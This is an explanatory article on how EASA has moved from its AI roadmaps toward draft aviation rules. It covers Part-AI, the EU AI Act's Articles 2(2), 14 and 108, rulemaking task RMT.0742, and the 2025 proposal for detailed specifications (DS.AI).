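In 2024 the news site AVweb reported that EASA had "recently released its annual update to Roadmap 2.0". AVweb probably mistook Issue 02 of EASA's concept paper, published that March and covered by AIN (2024) in May, for a new edition of the roadmap. The AVweb article does not name a new version, the long passage it quotes comes from the 2023 text, and EASA's pages show no such update.

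## From a plan to draft rules under the EU AI Act

EASA already planned to make rules for AI in 2020. The action plans in both roadmaps end with final guidance that EASA would develop "mainly through rulemaking". In 2023, Roadmap 2.0 added a chapter on rulemaking and a design for the rules, which EASA fitted to the EU AI Act. Nobody had yet proposed that law when Roadmap 1.0 came out.

### Existing rules as an open framework

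In 2020 EASA thought much of the existing legal text could stay. Its example was CS 25.1309, the paragraph on the safety of equipment and systems in the certification specifications for large aeroplanes, which requires failures to be less likely the worse their consequences. That applies to a neural network as well as to a hydraulic pump, but applicants had no accepted way to show that a trained network complied. EASA thought the rules for operations, maintenance, air traffic management and aerodromes also left room for AI, though it expected to adapt them to particular uses, such as flying with a reduced crew.

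EASA's founding law, the Basic Regulation of 2018, favours rules that state an objective and allow different ways of meeting it. On that basis, EASA promised a common policy for all domains "rather than issuing domain-specific guidance".

By 2023, EASA had partly changed its mind. Work on the concept papers had confirmed that the problems were largely the same across aviation, but EASA had also found that some were specific to a domain. For example, the developers of the traffic camera and the air traffic control tool both have to show that their data represent the conditions their system will meet, and one rule can cover that. But the camera is part of an aircraft design that EASA certifies, while the tool belongs to an air traffic service whose controllers hold licences under a separate regulation. If the tool changes what controllers need to know, the licensing rules have to change as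 well.

### The design for Part-AI

EU aviation law groups its detailed requirements into annexes called Parts. Part 21, for example, covers the certification of aircraft and the organisations that design and build them. As a first step, EASA planned a new Part-AI that would apply across all domains and contain three sets of requirements:

- for authorities (Part-AI.AR)
- for organisations (Part-AI.OR)
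- for AI trustworthiness (Part-AI.TR), based on the four building blocks

EASA said little about the first two. For organisations, it pointed to a section of the concept paper that is partly about training. The requirements for authorities might specify what expertise, documents, audit access and test evidence an authority needs to oversee AI properly, a question EASA put to Asia-Pacific regulators in September 2026.

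Acceptable means of compliance and guidance would sit below Part-AI, and industry standards below those. Conventional software already works this way: ED-12C is the industry standard, and EASA recognises it in AMC 20-115D. For AI, EASA planned to turn the "anticipated" means of compliance in its concept papers into official ones, which would refer to industry standards and cover what those standards left out.

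By 2020 EASA had joined the main standards effort, a joint project of EUROCAE's working group WG-114 and the G-34 committee of SAE, an American standards body. By 2023 it was also following two committees whose AI standards cover all industries, one international (ISO/IEC SC 42) and one European (CEN-CENELEC JTC 21). It wanted its guidance to agree with their standards as far as practicable, including in terminology. Leaving detail to standards makes the detail easier to update, since EASA can recognise a new edition without waiting for the EU to amend a regulation. But applicants may have to wait for the committees to finish the standards.

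In the second step, EASA would go through the domains one at a time, identifying which requirements applied only to that domain and what changes the existing rules needed before Part-AI could work alongside them.

### How the AI Act applies to aviation

The AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, covers AI in all sectors. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, and it entered into force on 1 August 2024. It bans a few practices and imposes most of its detailed requirements on "high-risk" systems, which normally must pass a conformity assessment before anyone can sell or use them. Aircraft manufacturers already need EASA's approval, so if the Act had applied to them in full, they would have faced two approval systems for the same product.

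EU lawmakers avoided this in Article 2(2). It concerns high-risk AI in products covered by a list of sector laws, one of which is the Basic Regulation. In the text adopted in 2024, only these provisions apply to such systems directly:

- Article 6(1), which determines whether the system is high-risk
- Articles 102 to 109, which amend other EU laws
- Article 112, under which the Commission reviews the Act

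The Act's high-risk requirements, in Chapter III, Section 2, do not apply directly, and neither does its conformity assessment. Article 57, which covers "sandboxes" where companies try out AI under a regulator's supervision, applies only once the sector's own law includes those requirements.

The Act's high-risk requirements reach aviation through Article 108, which was Article 81 in the 2021 proposal that EASA discussed in its roadmap. The article amends the Basic Regulation so that future EU rules on AI safety components in airworthiness, air traffic management and unmanned aircraft must take those requirements into account. A company that wants to certify the traffic camera will therefore look to aviation rules for its obligations. This arrangement applies only to products, so an airline that uses AI to screen job applicants has to follow the Act itself, like any other employer.

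EASA wrote in 2023 that it had built its concept papers for "full compatibility" with the high-risk requirements. It promised a complete cross-reference once the Act was final. Most of the requirements do have a close counterpart in the roadmap:

| High-risk requirement in the AI Act | Closest counterpart in Roadmap 2.0 |
|---|---|
| Risk management (Article 9) | Safety and security assessments, risk mitigation |
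| Data and data governance (Article 10) | Data management within AI assurance |
| Technical documentation (Article 11) | No separate heading; part of the evidence an applicant submits |
| Record-keeping (Article 12) | Data recording for monitoring and accident investigation |
| Transparency towards those who use the system (Article 13) | Explanations for pilots and controllers |
| Human oversight (Article 14) | Classification by level, human factors |
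| Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (Article 15) | AI assurance, security assessment |

"Full compatibility" was still a generous description in May 2023, because the Act was a proposal that Parliament and the member states could change, and EASA had postponed its guidance on how organisations govern their data. The two schemes also grade risk differently. Under the Act, a system is either high-risk or not, and every high-risk system faces the same list of requirements. EASA adjusts the depth of its requirements to the level of AI and to how much harm a failure could do. Since the EU only has to take the Act's requirements into account, EASA can keep its finer scale.

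The Act also changed what EASA meant by following EU policy. In the 2020 action plan, EASA said it would reflect voluntary EU guidelines on matters such as fairness and transparency. In 2023 it replaced "guidelines" with "regulation and directives".

### Human oversight under Article 14

Under Article 14, developers must design a high-risk system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. Levels 1 and 2 fit this requirement easily, because a pilot or controller can reject or stop what the system does. At Level 3B, nobody can override the system. EASA's example is a drone that has lost its communication link and has to keep itself safe. EASA warned that truly autonomous products "may require an update" of Article 14.

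Article 14 does not apply directly to aircraft, so it would not by itself outlaw such a product. The difficulty would arise when the EU wrote the aviation rule, because it would have to take Article 14 into account. It would not have to copy the article, so EASA could argue that another safeguard achieves the same purpose, such as the independent technical watchdog it described for Level 3 in its June 2026 draft concept paper. But Article 14 calls for oversight by "natural persons", which would not include a technical watchdog. Changing the article would remove the doubt, which is probably why EASA raised the possibility.

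The issue has become more pressing since 2023. When EASA released the June 2026 draft, it said Level 3 opened the way to operations in which the human user might be "remotely present, or not present", Ryan reported. In its September paper, EASA asked who would remain responsible for a decision under advanced automation. It also observed that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough, because the person needs a workable role, with training, alerts and a way to take over. A remote supervisor of fifty drones might satisfy the wording of Article 14 but still be unable to help when two fail at once.

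### The rulemaking task

EASA turned the plan into a formal rulemaking task, RMT.0742. EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, the task's terms of reference, divides the work into four subtasks that roughly follow the roadmap's two steps:

| Roadmap 2.0 | Subtask in RMT.0742 | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1, Part-AI | 1. Regulatory framework responding to the AI Act's high-risk requirements | In draft |
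| Step 1, supporting material | 2. General means of compliance and guidance | In draft |
| Step 2, domain rules | 3. Changes for the domains named in Article 108 | No public draft |
| Step 2, domain rules | 4. Changes for other domains, such as aerodromes | No public draft |

The split between subtasks 3 and 4 comes from the Act. The roadmap made no distinction between domains, but Article 108 has since created an obligation for some of them. EASA is also free to write AI rules for aerodromes, and intends to.

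The second half of the task is much larger than the first. EASA lists seventeen regulations or regulatory frameworks that it may amend, on subjects including aircraft certification, maintenance, pilot medicals, air traffic controllers' licences, drones, air taxis, ground handling and information security. The affected parties range from aircraft designers to training schools.

EASA based the task on Issue 02 of the concept paper, which covers machine learning at Levels 1 and 2. Issue 02 does not cover Level 3 or the techniques EASA added in the June 2026 draft. If EASA wants rules for these by 2028, it will presumably have to widen the task or start another.

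### The first proposal

EASA published its first draft, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. It has an explanatory note and a second document with the proposed specifications, means of compliance and guidance, which cover AI assurance, human factors and ethics for Level 1 and Level 2 systems. The draft is limited to data-driven AI, as AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025) reported, and specifically to supervised and unsupervised learning, according to Aviación al Día. The requirements apply regardless of aviation domain but not to every type of AI, although Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* calls them "technology-independent". The draft has no specifications for knowledge-based systems, whose revival had helped prompt Roadmap 2.0.

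The draft also differs from the plan in form. Part-AI was to be part of an EU regulation, binding on authorities and companies. EASA instead proposed "detailed specifications" (DS.AI), technical material that it adopts itself. In EASA's list of consultations, drafts that would change a regulation carry the label "IR", for implementing rules, as the 2026 draft on aerodromes does. The entry for NPA 2025-07 names only DS.AI and its supporting material.

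The specifications would be binding only if a regulation referred to them. EASA already uses this arrangement for air traffic control ground equipment, where regulations establish the system of certificates and declarations and detailed specifications supply the technical content. For AI, the domain rules would contain that reference. With DS.AI and an amended certification rule in place, every applicant could face the kind of obligation that EASA now imposes project by project through a special condition.

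Judging by its title, DS.AI covers only the third part of Part-AI, on trustworthiness. Requirements for organisations and authorities would then have to come later, perhaps as additions to the domain regulations, many of which already have chapters on both. Such additions would be less visible than a single Part-AI, but easier for a company already working under Part 21, because it would not have to consult a second set of organisational rules.

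EASA expects the material to maintain the current level of safety while helping innovation and efficiency. It also wants to allow "controlled experimentation with AI in lower-risk areas", as quoted by AIN.

### The second proposal and the AI Act's deadlines

Unmanned Airspace reported at the launch that the consultation would last three months. EASA's list gives a closing date of 10 March 2026, four months after the consultation opened, so EASA probably extended it. EASA's replies were still pending in September, so it was unclear which parts of DS.AI would stay unchanged.

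EASA had announced a second proposal for 2026 that would build the general framework into the rules of each domain, but it had not opened one for public comment by 2 December. The newest notice on its consultation list that day was NPA 2026-03, on large aeroplanes, and the year's two earlier notices concerned aerodromes and environmental protection. EASA may have shown a draft to a smaller group. According to EASA's *Notices of Proposed Amendment (NPAs)*, the agency consults on some drafts only with member states, advisory bodies or experts, and lists those separately.

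The domain rules also have to address AI tools used on the ground, such as a neural network that a maintenance company uses to look for cracks in photographs of engine blades. In its September paper, EASA proposed basing the requirements on how much the company relies on the tool. If an inspector independently checks every result, the tool may need no formal qualification. If the company uses the network to clear blades that no person examines, the tool should be qualified to a standard that matches the risk. EASA left the exact threshold to the rules for each domain.

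Even if EASA published a proposal in the last weeks of 2026, it would still have to collect and answer comments, then send the Commission an opinion on any change to a regulation, and the Commission would have to adopt the change. EASA can adopt DS.AI by its own decision, so the specifications could be final well before any domain rule refers to them.

The AI Act puts little direct pressure on this timetable, because its high-risk requirements bind aviation products only through aviation law, and Article 108 sets no date by which the EU must add them to that law. For AI in other regulated products, the requirements were originally due to apply from August 2027, and in November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay of up to a year. A delay could still affect EASA through the European standards for the Act, whose lateness was one of the Commission's reasons for the proposal. JTC 21 is writing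 those standards, and it is one of the committees whose terms and concepts EASA wants to match.
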